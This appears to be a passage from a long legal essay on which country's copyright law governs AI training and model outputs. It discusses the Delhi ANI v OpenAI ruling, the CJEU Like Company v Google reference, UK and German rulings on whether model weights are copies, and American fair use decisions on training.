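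OpenAI also argued that the Copyright Act could not apply to training on servers in the United States. Bansal called the storage there a mere "terminal step" in a chain of events that began when OpenAI obtained ANI's articles from India. In his view, the Act does not require a court to look only at the last step. He relied on *Blueberry Books v Google India* (2016), in which two appeal judges in Delhi had rejected a similar defence, and on *Neetu Singh v Telegram* (2022). He added that infringers could escape Indian law by putting their servers abroad if he accepted OpenAI's argument.

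A developer can rent machines almost anywhere, so a rule based on the machines' location lets it choose which law applies. Under Bansal's approach, a developer that takes articles from India could not avoid Indian law by moving its machines. It is harder to identify what OpenAI did in India that the Copyright Act forbids. The Act gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce a work, which includes storing it electronically. Requesting a page from a server in Mumbai, as any browser does, is not reproduction, and OpenAI stored the articles in the United States. Bansal's approach therefore links a lawful act in India to an act that Indian copyright law would not ordinarily cover.

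*Neetu Singh* does not fill this gap. A teacher wanted to know who was sharing pirated copies of her course materials on Telegram, and Telegram said the data was in Singapore. The copies were reaching students in India, so the foreign servers mattered only for finding out who was responsible. Sookman's objection to the Ontario ruling, that a copy is made only where someone fixes it in material form, applies at least as strongly here.

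Bansal's reasoning works equally well for other countries. In the running example, judges in London, Toronto, Delhi and Munich could each say that the chain began on a local server. Each could rule only on the articles that the crawler took from their own country, and ANI cannot sue over another agency's reports. Damages can be limited in the same way, but an injunction cannot, because the developer produces one set of weights from all the material and has no simple way to remove one publisher's share. A court that banned the use of a model trained on ANI's articles would be banning a model trained on everyone else's articles too. The country with the strictest law could therefore end up controlling all of the training, even though its formal claim covered only a small part.

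Bansal seems to have been aware of the problem when he considered the remedy. He thought an order restraining training would have consequences far beyond the dispute, and that money could compensate ANI if it won at trial.

The chain of copying that connects training to a particular country is also easy to break or extend. Many news sites deliver their pages through networks of servers that keep copies close to readers, so a crawler in Virginia may receive an Indian article from a machine in Virginia. A developer that trains on Common Crawl may fetch nothing from India, because Common Crawl fetched the pages years earlier. If that earlier fetching counts as part of the chain, training on the open web involves nearly every country, but if it doesn't, a developer can avoid Indian law by getting its data from a middleman.

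AZB & Partners read the ruling as depending on the owner being based in India and the service reaching Indian users. On that reading, the server's location hardly matters, and the test is closer to one based on where the effects fall than one based on where copying starts. The firm also notes that Bansal left open whether the Copyright Act governs every aspect of training abroad.

OpenAI lost the argument over territory but still won the ruling, because Bansal thought its storage of the articles was probably fair dealing. Applying the claimant's own law to training therefore does not guarantee the claimant a better result. ANI gained little from the extension of Indian law, though it might have faced a harder or an easier argument in California.

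### *Like Company v Google*

Like Company runs several Hungarian news websites. It sued Google Ireland in the Budapest Regional Court over what Google's Gemini chatbot did with its articles. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes the dispute as one over an unauthorised summary of a story about relocating dolphins. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the company alleges that Google trained Gemini's language models on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them and made them available to the public several times between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024.

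Like Company relies on a right, separate from an author's copyright, that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, Like Company argues that Gemini's answers replace visits to its website and so reduce its advertising income. Google denies that Gemini stores or retrieves copies of articles.

The Hungarian court paused the case and sent four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which received them on 3 April 2025. Two are about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The case is the first about generative AI to reach the Court.

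#### One act or two

The Court heard the parties on 10 March 2026. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes an exchange at the hearing between Google's lawyer and Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General in the case. An Advocate General is an independent adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, though they usually follow it.

Szpunar asked about the place of training, assuming that Rome II points to the law of the country where the training occurred. Google's lawyer disagreed, saying that Hungarian law applied because Like Company sought protection in Hungary, but that it could not cover training done elsewhere. Milejska's and Poesen's accounts differ on the same point, and Google's position matches Poesen's. Defendants have good reason to prefer that account, because under it the training claim fails without any argument about fair use.

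Szpunar then suggested that, to find where the damage occurred, the Court might have to consider all the conduct that led to the infringement. He cited *Acacia* (2022), a case about the design of car wheel rims that an Italian company sold in Germany. He also compared a model to a book that someone copies without permission in one country and distributes in another. Google's lawyer replied that copyright consists of separate rights, such as reproduction and distribution, and that a court must look at each one individually. The lawyer cited *Austro-Mechana* (2022), a case about cloud storage in which the Court had analysed separate acts differently. Szpunar answered that the analogy did not hold because *Austro-Mechana* concerned private copying.

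*Acacia* is an awkward precedent for combining the two acts. It concerned an EU design, a single right that covers the whole Union, and Rome II has a separate paragraph for rights of that kind. Hungarian and American copyrights are separate rights, and they remain separate even if a court treats the defendant's acts as one. Combining the acts also leaves open which country's law should govern them. In *Nintendo v BigBen* (2017), another design case, the Court told judges to assess the defendant's conduct as a whole and then apply the law of the place where the initial infringing act occurred. For Gemini, that approach could put the entire dispute, including the claims about its answers, under the law of the country where Google first copied the articles, which is presumably not the result Like Company wants.

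Guadamuz wants the Court to treat training and answers separately. He objects to the comparison with a book because he thinks training produces a model that contains no copies as such. He prefers to compare the model to a person who reads a book in one country and recites or summarises it in another. He also notes that the copying may have been lawful where it happened, for example as fair use, and that many answers draw on a live web search and have no connection with training.

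His comparison with a reader depends on the disputed question of whether a model contains the works it was trained on. The point about live search is stronger because it doesn't depend on that question. If Gemini finds today's article on the web and summarises it, the copying for that answer happens now, and a court can decide whether it infringes without knowing where Google trained the model. Where a model reproduces a text from its weights, however, the training does help to explain the answer, so Szpunar's suggestion would have some logic. It would still not show that Hungarian law covers the copying done during training.

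#### The opinion of November 2026

The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, discusses training and the chatbot's answers in separate parts rather than as a single act. Szpunar advises the Court to declare the two training questions inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini and because training is not an online use of a press publication.

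He discusses training anyway, including whether EU law can protect against training carried out outside the Union. He counts this among the hypothetical matters, on which he says he will sometimes give only a provisional view that he may refine in future cases. He considers territory before the text and data mining exception, which he thinks allows training in principle. That order makes sense because copying that EU law does not cover needs no exception.

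Szpunar concludes that the press publishers' right can apply to the chatbot's answers in accordance with the principle of territoriality. Hungarian publishers can therefore get a ruling on those answers even if they get none on training. In both *ANI* and *Like Company*, the evidence pointed to live search rather than training. Bansal noted that the models' training data ended before ANI published the articles it relied on, so ChatGPT had more likely found them online.

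AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reported that the judgment should follow within about six months of the opinion. If the judges accept the advice on admissibility, they will not decide whether EU law covers training abroad, and another national court will have to refer the question in a case with better evidence.

### The American rule and its exception

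Many of the largest developers train in the United States, so American courts more often face the reverse question of how far their own copyright law applies to a developer's activities abroad. The leading case is *Subafilms v MGM-Pathe* (1994), about the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine*. The film's owners sued MGM/UA over videocassettes, some of which Warner Bros. had sold abroad with MGM/UA's authorisation. They argued that giving this authorisation in the United States infringed American copyright. A full bench of the Ninth Circuit held that authorising an act in the United States is not infringement if the act happens entirely abroad.

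As a fallback, the owners argued that American law should apply to foreign infringement that causes harm in the United States. The court rejected this too. It said that such a rule would disrupt the treaty system, in which each country applies its own law to infringement on its territory, and that Congress should decide whether to change it.

If a company in California ordered its engineers to train a model entirely on machines in Singapore, *Subafilms* suggests that the order would not infringe American copyright, even if the crawler had taken the articles from servers in New York. Bansal's reasoning leads to the opposite result, because the chain would have begun in the United States.

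Under the predicate-act doctrine, American courts allow a copyright owner to recover some foreign profits if the copying began with an infringement in the United States. In *Sheldon v MGM* (1939), a studio had made the negatives of an infringing film in the United States and then earned money by showing the film abroad. Judge Learned Hand allowed the owners to share in the foreign profits because the negatives were themselves infringing copies. The Ninth Circuit applied the same doctrine in *Los Angeles News Service v Reuters* (1998), where a news company had made copies in New York of video of the 1992 Los Angeles riots and transmitted them to Europe and Africa. It later ruled in the same dispute that the owner could recover the infringer's profits but not the owner's own losses overseas.

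The American predicate-act doctrine resembles Bansal's chain, since both connect a domestic act with events abroad. But an American claimant must first prove an infringing act in the United States, whereas Bansal accepted access as enough. The doctrine also only increases the money an owner can recover, and does not make the foreign acts infringements of American copyright.

In the running example, the developer copied the publisher's articles onto American machines. If that copying was unlawful, the publisher could ask for a share of the profits the developer earned from it worldwide, including from subscribers in Toronto and Munich. If the copying was fair use, there is no infringing act on which to base a claim to the foreign profits. A European court whose jurisdiction rests only on local accessibility could award damages only for harm in its own country, so the American claim might be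 worth more than several European ones combined.

American copyright law reaches further than *Subafilms* might suggest when foreign companies send services into the country. In *Spanski v Telewizja Polska* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a Polish broadcaster had infringed American copyright by streaming television programmes from Poland to viewers in the United States, because the programmes appeared on screens there. Courts would probably treat an infringing chatbot answer shown to a user in the United States the same way, wherever the servers are.

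### Other rules that courts or legislatures could adopt

If the place of copying alone determines which copyright law applies, a developer can choose its law by choosing where to train. Scholars have proposed several other rules, and Poesen discusses most of them. In the running example, these rules would make the following laws apply.

| Rule | Law for the March 2021 copying and the training |
|---|---|
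| Place of copying (the present rule) | United States |
| Location of the scraped server | UK, Canada, India or Germany, depending on the article |
| Developer's home country | United States |
| Effects of the infringement | Any country where the release of the chatbot harmed the publisher |
| Weighing several factors, as in the CLIP Principles | Probably the United States |

#### The scraped server

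Peukert, a copyright scholar, has discussed a rule under which the law of the country where the scraped server is located decides whether a developer may train on the material, even if the training happens elsewhere. Poesen calls this the *lex scraping* approach, after Peukert. Publishers in countries with strict laws would gain most, since their local law would still apply when developers abroad train on their articles. A publisher could also gain by moving its files to a server in a strict country, so Poesen thinks the rule only recreates the problem in another form.

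Individual authors would gain less than publishers. A novelist in Lyon who posts stories on an American blogging platform does not choose the platform's servers and would probably be covered by American law. The rule would work worst for books from pirate libraries, because the pirates would choose the law by choosing where to host the files. Developers would also have to locate millions of servers, and the same page is often delivered from servers in several countries.

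#### The developer's home country

Under what Poesen calls the country of origin approach, the law of the country where the infringer resides would govern training. Its main attraction is that a single law would cover all of a model's training, as a single law covers a satellite broadcast under the EU's directive. A claimant would know in advance which country's law applied and could often sue there.

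Poesen objects that a developer can move its residence to a lenient country. It can, but that is harder than renting servers there. Under Rome II, a company's habitual residence is its place of central administration, so moving it means moving senior managers too. A developer might find it easier to set up a subsidiary abroad to do the training, so the rule would need to say which company's residence counts.

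The larger objection to the rule is that American and Chinese law would decide most disputes about works from the rest of the world, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. A European author would be no better off than now against a developer that trains in its own country. The rule would help that author mainly against a European developer that had trained abroad to avoid European law.

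#### Effects

Poesen finds it more promising to base territoriality on where an infringement has its effects. If a developer trains a model outside the EU on works protected by copyright in the EU and then sells the model there, the effects are likely to be felt in the EU. Moving the training machines abroad would no longer help the developer. Authors in large markets with strict laws would gain most, because developers are least willing to withdraw from those markets.

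A court would first have to decide what counts as an effect. A lost licence fee would affect the owner in its home country, where the developer may offer nothing, while a loss of readers would occur wherever those readers are. Either way, the owner has to prove the effect, and Bansal found that ANI had shown no loss of subscribers or syndication income.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. The developer in the example copied the articles in March 2021 and released its chatbot in December 2022. During those twenty-one months, nobody could have known which countries' laws governed the copying, because that depended on where the company would later sell. Copying that was lawful when it happened could become unlawful because of a product launch. A legislature could avoid this by regulating the sale instead of the earlier copying. Some scholars think the EU's AI Act, read with its Recital 106,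 does something similar, but Poesen and Quintais do not accept that the Act extends EU copyright to training abroad.

Courts could limit an effects test to countries that the developer targets. In a dispute about an online edition of Anne Frank's writings, Advocate General Rantos favoured applying a country's copyright law to websites that target that country, rather than to every website accessible there, as Szpunar had in an earlier case. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* suggests that this approach could give fuller effect to the AI Act's copyright duties, wherever the training takes place. Targeting suits websites and chatbots because they have an audience. Since training has no audience, a court could apply the test to it only by treating the training and the later release as parts of the same act, which would reopen the arguments about Szpunar's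 question at the hearing.

#### Weighing several factors

A court could also weigh several connections and choose the country with the strongest connection overall. Poesen gives the example of Article 3:603 of the CLIP Principles, model rules that a group of European scholars published in 2011. It allows a court to apply a single law to an infringement on the internet, that of the country most closely connected to it. The factors include the infringer's residence and principal place of business, where the main activities took place, and where the harm is substantial in relation to the whole infringement.

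For the developer in the example, three of these four factors point to the United States. The rule would therefore pose little risk to American developers, while a company that kept its offices and customers in Germany and only rented machines abroad might be subject to German law. That would address the offshoring that worries Poesen without affecting companies that train where they are based. Outcomes would be harder to predict, however, because two judges could weigh the same factors differently.

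Article 3:603 applies when an infringement arguably takes place in every country where people can receive the signals, as with a film on an open website. A chatbot's answers may fit that description, but copying articles onto machines in one data centre does not. The article also lets either party prove that the law of another country in the dispute differs on an essential point from the law the court would otherwise apply. The court must then apply the different national laws unless this would lead to inconsistent judgments, in which case it takes the differences into account in the remedy.

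EU courts could not adopt the rule on their own. Rome II lets a judge depart from the usual law for an ordinary tort when the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country, but Article 8, which covers intellectual property, has no such exception. The EU would have to amend the regulation.

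## Whether the finished model is itself a copy in every country that receives it

Every rule that Poesen discusses would extend a country's copyright law to copying done elsewhere. Copyright owners would not need these rules if the finished weights contained their works. Anyone who stored the weights in Frankfurt or downloaded them in Manchester would then be copying the works there. German or British law would apply in the ordinary way, and it would matter much less where the developer had trained the model.

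Lemley and Cooper (2026) argue in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that if a model contains a copy in the legal sense, making the model is direct infringement unless an exception such as fair use applies, even if nobody ever asks the model for the work. If the model instead holds only information it can use to assemble the work on request, the answer may infringe but the model probably does not.

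More than a hundred copyright suits over generative AI are pending, but no American court has yet decided whether a finished model is itself a copy of the works it was trained on. An English court and a German court gave the first answers in November 2025, a week apart, and they seem to have reached opposite conclusions.

### Memorisation

Most passages and pictures in the training data have only a slight effect on a model's weights. Some affect the weights so strongly that the model can later reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Getting the material back out is called extraction. Lawyers now often start from a definition proposed by Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann. Under it, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece.

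Repetition is thought to be the usual cause. A famous lyric may appear on thousands of web pages, so the model is trained on it thousands of times even if the developer goes through the dataset only once.

A model produces text a piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities that its weights determine. The weights do not contain a memorised text as a file that someone could open. If the model gives the right next word a probability of 99 percent at every step, it will recite a particular 100-word passage without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. At 90 percent per word, it will do so about once in 38,000 attempts. Copyright law has never needed a rule for how likely a model must be to reproduce a text before the model counts as a copy of that text.

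Cooper, Lemley and several colleagues measured these probabilities in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave models a short passage from a book and calculated how likely each model was to continue it word for word. The largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel and *1984* almost entirely. The legal answer may therefore differ between models and between books, so the same weights might infringe J. K. Rowling's copyright but not that of a novelist with modest sales. The team thinks this variation makes class actions a poor fit for these claims.

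*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that reconstructing training data from a model does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy. It also cites the legal scholar Oren Bracha's objection that focusing on the physical side of copying brings in matters outside the expression that copyright protects. The first argument is reasonable when a researcher feeds in half a page to get the next line, or tries thousands of prompts and keeps the one that worked, but it is much weaker when a few opening words produce a whole chapter.

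Lemley and Cooper think that under current law, American courts will most likely settle on a functional test, in which a model contains a copy of a work only if a user can extract the work without much difficulty. They find this test unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss, though he had no clients when the article appeared.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

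Getty Images, which licenses photographs to businesses in more than 200 countries, sued the British company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of photographs from Getty's websites to train the model. Some of the model's pictures carried a blurred version of Getty's watermark.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) went to trial in the High Court in June 2025, but Getty had dropped much of its case by the time of the judgment. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that anyone had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK, and abandoned that claim. Stability had stored the images and trained the model on Amazon's cloud machines in the United States. The home-country rule that Poesen discusses would have applied English law to this training because the developer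 was English. Under the rule that English courts actually apply, Stability's nationality made no difference.

Getty also dropped its claim over the pictures the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty relied on. A claim for copying its database ended along with the other two. Justice Joanna Smith later dismissed all three, but had the order record that Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest, in the UK or elsewhere, that a court had ruled on them. She also wrote that Getty might be able to sue over training where the training had happened, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

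#### An article that is an infringing copy

Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. Under section 22 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes by importing into the UK, other than for private and domestic use, an "article" that they know or have reason to believe is an infringing copy. Section 23 covers selling or distributing such an article, or possessing it in the course of a business. Under section 27(3), an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

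Pirate DVDs illustrate Parliament's purpose. A factory abroad can press them without breaking British law, but a dealer who brings them into the UK still infringes. The court asks whether British law would have allowed the pressing if the factory had been in Britain.

Getty wanted the same treatment for model weights. It argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy when they arrived in the UK, because they could not have been made without copying its photographs into the training machines, and that copying would have infringed if Stability had done it in the UK. Getty did not claim that the model stored any of the photographs. Stability replied that an article had to be a physical object, and that its model had never had "the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work".

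Smith rejected the argument about physical objects. Under section 17 of the Act, copying includes storing a work "in any medium by electronic means". Parliament cannot have meant to protect owners against copies on floppy disks but not against copies in the cloud, which did not exist in 1988. An article could therefore be intangible. The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, adds that she accepted a download could count as importation. According to another firm, Paul Weiss, she would also have found that Stability had the necessary knowledge.

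Getty still lost, because Smith held that an infringing copy has to be a copy. She relied on *Sony v Ball* (2004), in which a memory chip in a games console was an infringing copy only during the fraction of a second when it held the game's data. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph, even briefly. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" that they had learnt.

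This finding rested on narrow evidence. An expert witness, Professor Brox, pointed out that the LAION-5B dataset takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights for the early versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times smaller. The weights therefore cannot hold every picture, but they could still hold some. Experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training data. Getty offered no evidence that any of its own photographs could be reproduced this way, and the judge did not have to decide what would follow if one could.

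#### The appeal

In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ, and said no court had considered it for an AI model. Stability had already retired all the versions in dispute, so the appeal matters mainly for other models.

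Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI* (2026) argues for Getty. Under section 27(3), an article is "also" an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The firm reads "also" to mean that Parliament added a separate definition, which depends on how the article was made and not on what it contains. It compares training to baking a cake, where "making" includes mixing the ingredients as well as taking the sponge out of the oven.

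This reading fits the words of the subsection, but it is very broad. If an editor cut a film on a computer running pirated software, making the film would involve infringing the copyright in the software, yet few people would call the film an infringing copy of the software. Getty could reply that the photographs shape the weights in a way that editing software does not shape a film. The court would then need a test for how much shaping is enough, and the Act does not contain one.

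Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, thinks a win for Getty could prevent UK businesses from possessing, selling or distributing a model if its developer had trained it without permission or an excuse under British law. The American developer in the running example might have a complete fair use defence at home and still be unable to supply its weights to a British company, because the test in section 27(3) is how British law would have treated the training. The infringing act would be the import, so territoriality would formally survive, but in practice British exceptions would govern training in Texas.

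The rule would also cover far more works than the model has memorised. Anyone whose photograph was in the training data could claim that the whole model is an infringing copy of it, even if the photograph had no detectable effect on the weights.

Fairhurst doubts that the appeal is as purely a question of law as Smith suggested, because so much depends on what Getty conceded about storage. Carpmaels & Ransford also think Getty cannot now argue that the weights store its photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026, and no judgment had appeared by early December. The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, has warned about offshore training in connection with the appeal. Under Smith's ruling, a developer can train a model abroad and bring it into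 the UK, provided no copyright owner can prove that the weights store its work.

### *GEMA v OpenAI*

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store specific training data and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset. It also argued that the user who requested an answer was responsible for any copy in it.

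The court ruled mainly for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that the weights contained the lyrics, because they were too long and complex for the match to be chance. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the judges thought it irrelevant that the weights held the lyrics only as probabilities. They treated the memorised lyrics in the weights as one reproduction and the lyrics in the answers as another. They also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, since it had chosen the training data and simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics. The court did not think the text and data mining exception covered memorised lyrics.

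The English and German courts had very different evidence, although Lemley and Cooper present their rulings as opposites. GEMA submitted whole verses that ChatGPT had recited, whereas Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stored none of its photographs. A claimant with GEMA's evidence could succeed under Smith's reasoning, because she thought an electronic copy in an intangible medium could be an infringing copy. The courts might still disagree about whether a set of probabilities can "store" a work, but the Getty case did not test that.

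The Munich ruling concerned song lyrics, which are about the easiest kind of work for a model to memorise because they are short and fans post them everywhere. It gives little help to the publisher in the running example, whose articles may each have appeared on only a handful of pages. The publisher would have to show which of its articles the model can reproduce, and a developer can make this harder by filtering the model's answers without changing its weights. OpenAI has appealed, so a higher German court may take a different view.

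### The Advocate General on the trained model

The Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole EU, because the reproduction right comes from an EU directive. *Like Company v Google* gave it a first opportunity. In his opinion in that case, Advocate General Szpunar discusses "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying before and during training, but places both under the proposition that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction.

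This carries less weight than the part of his opinion about live search, because he regards the training questions as hypothetical. Like Company's case would also be a poor test of the status of weights, since there is no evidence that its articles were used for training, let alone memorised. A dispute like GEMA's, in which the claimant can show that a model outputs the work from memory, would raise the question much more directly.

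### Downloadable weights and models on foreign servers

A ruling that weights are copies would affect downloadable models much more than chatbots hosted abroad, because a download brings the weights into the user's country, while a chatbot on a foreign server sends only answers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that a British ruling against model weights would stop companies supplying downloadable models but not cloud-based ones, as long as the servers were outside the UK. It expects developers to keep their weights on foreign servers for this reason.

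If the Californian developer in the running example publishes its weights and also runs its chatbot from American servers, the views above would lead to the following results.

| View | Someone downloads the weights locally | The weights stay on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| High Court in *Getty* | A business that imports them infringes only if they have at some point contained the work and it has reason to know this | Nothing enters the UK except the answers |
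| Getty's argument on appeal | A business that imports them infringes if the training would have broken British law and it has reason to know this | Nothing enters the UK except the answers |
| Munich court in *GEMA* | The download copies every memorised lyric in Germany | German law does not cover the weights, but it covers answers that repeat lyrics to users in Germany |
| Lemley and Cooper's prediction for the United States | The download copies any work that users can easily extract | American law covers the weights, because the servers are there |

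If the weights contain a work, a British downloader is in a worse position than the first two rows suggest. Downloading them would also be ordinary copying under section 17, for which the copyright owner does not have to prove knowledge. A hobbyist would lose the protection that section 22 gives to private imports, and a small firm that had never heard of the song or photograph would be liable along with the developer that trained the model.

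A developer that keeps its weights abroad can still face claims over what its model produces. Getty won a small part of its case on this point, when Smith found that some versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed Getty's trade marks by producing pictures with its watermarks for users in the UK. For the earliest versions, she held Stability responsible only when people had used them through its own online services, and not when they had downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Hosting a model therefore makes a company responsible for more of the output than publishing the weights would, but carries less risk of claims over the weights themselves.

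Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues worry that if a model counts as a copy of the works it has memorised, copyright may treat openly distributed models worse than closed ones. Two companies could train on the same books and produce models that had memorised the same chapters. The company that let researchers and small firms download its model would be distributing copies in every country with an internet connection, while the company that kept its model private would be storing a few copies in places it chose. Copyright's purpose doesn't seem to justify that difference, since readers could get the same chapters from either model.

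Developers cannot always keep their weights out of strict countries, however. Some customers require their data to stay in their own country, and distant servers respond more slowly, so companies rent machines near their users, as the Canadian news publishers allege OpenAI did in Toronto. Companies that build a model into a phone have even less choice, because the weights enter each country inside a physical object. There would then be no dispute in the UK over whether an article can be intangible.

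## What fair use, fair dealing and text-mining exceptions allow

When a country's copyright law covers the copying, the developer can still win under an exception in that law. Two rulings from 2026 do not fit the common view among lawyers that American fair use is more lenient than the fair dealing of Commonwealth countries. In July the Delhi judge in *ANI v OpenAI* found that storing news articles to train ChatGPT's models was probably fair dealing. In September an American appeals court held that a company's use of a legal publisher's summaries to train an AI search tool was not fair use.

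Copyright treaties let countries adopt different exceptions. Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention lets members permit copying in certain special cases, provided it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. This "three-step test" is loose enough that countries can argue that an open-ended defence, a closed list of purposes and a specific permission for data analysis all satisfy it.

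### Fair use in the United States

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors, which a court weighs together:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took, compared with the whole
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The user of a work has to prove that the use is fair. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. The US Supreme Court made this harder to show in *Andy Warhol Foundation v Goldsmith* (2023). A magazine had licensed Warhol's portrait of Prince, which was based on a photograph. The Court held that the licence served much the same purpose as the photograph, and that the portrait's new style was not enough to make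 the use transformative.

American judges have applied the four factors to AI training in three main rulings. In *Bartz v Anthropic* (June 2025), three writers sued over books that Anthropic had used to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup in San Francisco considered each use separately. He held that the training and the scanning were fair use, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent central library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called this a somewhat nuanced approach.

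Two days later, in the same district, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued over the training of Llama, for which Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries.

The third ruling concerns a much smaller system, a search engine that Ross Intelligence built to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for its legal database, Westlaw. In February 2025 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld that result in an opinion by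 Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, it was the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

#### The purpose of the copying

Alsup called the training of Claude "exceedingly transformative" and compared the model to a reader who aspires to be a writer. Chhabria also thought Meta's use was highly transformative, because people read books for entertainment or education, while Meta used them to build a tool that can edit an email or write computer code.

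Ross made a similar argument. Westlaw shows its headnotes to lawyers, but Ross used them only in training and showed its customers only passages from public court opinions. The Third Circuit accepted that this intermediate step "arguably" made a slight difference. But the court looked at the purpose of the training, which was to help people find relevant law, as the headnotes do. It called the use "minimally transformative, at best" (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

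The result depends heavily on how generally a judge describes the purpose. Ross's copying would have looked new if the judge had described its purpose as "teaching a computer to match questions with answers", while a chatbot described as "telling people about the news" has much the same purpose as a newspaper. A general-purpose model has so many uses that a judge can reasonably describe it either way, and Brinsa advises AI companies to read this part of the opinion closely.

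#### The kind of work and the amount

The second factor rarely decides a case. It favoured the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, because copyright protects novels and memoirs more strongly than factual writing. It slightly favoured Ross, because headnotes are largely factual and Thomson Reuters had already published them.

On the third factor, Anthropic and Meta had copied whole books, which would normally count against them. Both judges excused this because they thought a model learns better from whole books and because neither company was offering the books to the public. Ross had copied only 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, and Bibas had decided this factor in its favour. The appeals court decided it against Ross because each headnote was a complete work. Montgomery-Reeves also wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," since Ross could have written its questions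 from roughly ten million free court opinions.

That reasoning is harder to apply to a large language model. Ross had a free substitute for what it took, but a developer cannot easily train a model to write modern English about current subjects using books old enough to be out of copyright. Copyright owners answer that the developer can buy a licence, which leads to the dispute over the fourth factor.

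#### Harm to the market

The simplest harm is substitution, in which people use the defendant's product instead of paying for the original. Ross advertised its service as a replacement for Westlaw, and some law firms switched, so this factor went against it. Substitution was harder to show in the book cases. The writers suing Anthropic did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. In *Kadrey*, tests designed to make Llama repeat the plaintiffs' books produced no more than 50 words from any of them. Other authors may have better evidence, since Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues found that a later Llama model had memorised some famous novels almost entirely.

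A copyright owner can also lose licence fees that the developer would otherwise have paid. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count this loss. Chhabria thought the argument circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the use is not fair. Bibas did count Ross's effect on a potential market for AI training data. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a lobby group for copyright owners, relies on such a market in a brief to the New York court hearing authors' and publishers' claims against OpenAI, saying that there are now robust markets for training licences. As developers sign more deals with publishers, it becomes harder to claim that no such market exists, though Chhabria's point about circularity would still need an answer.

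The two Californian judges disagreed most about dilution, the harm from a flood of new works that compete with the originals without copying them. Alsup thought copyright did not protect authors from this. He said the complaint was no different from objecting that schools teach children to write well, which also produces competing works. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. He thought dilution would often defeat fair use and that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases. He ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution, and he stressed that the ruling did not mean Meta's training was lawful. The U.S. Copyright Office had supported a similar theory a month earlier while admitting that it was untested.

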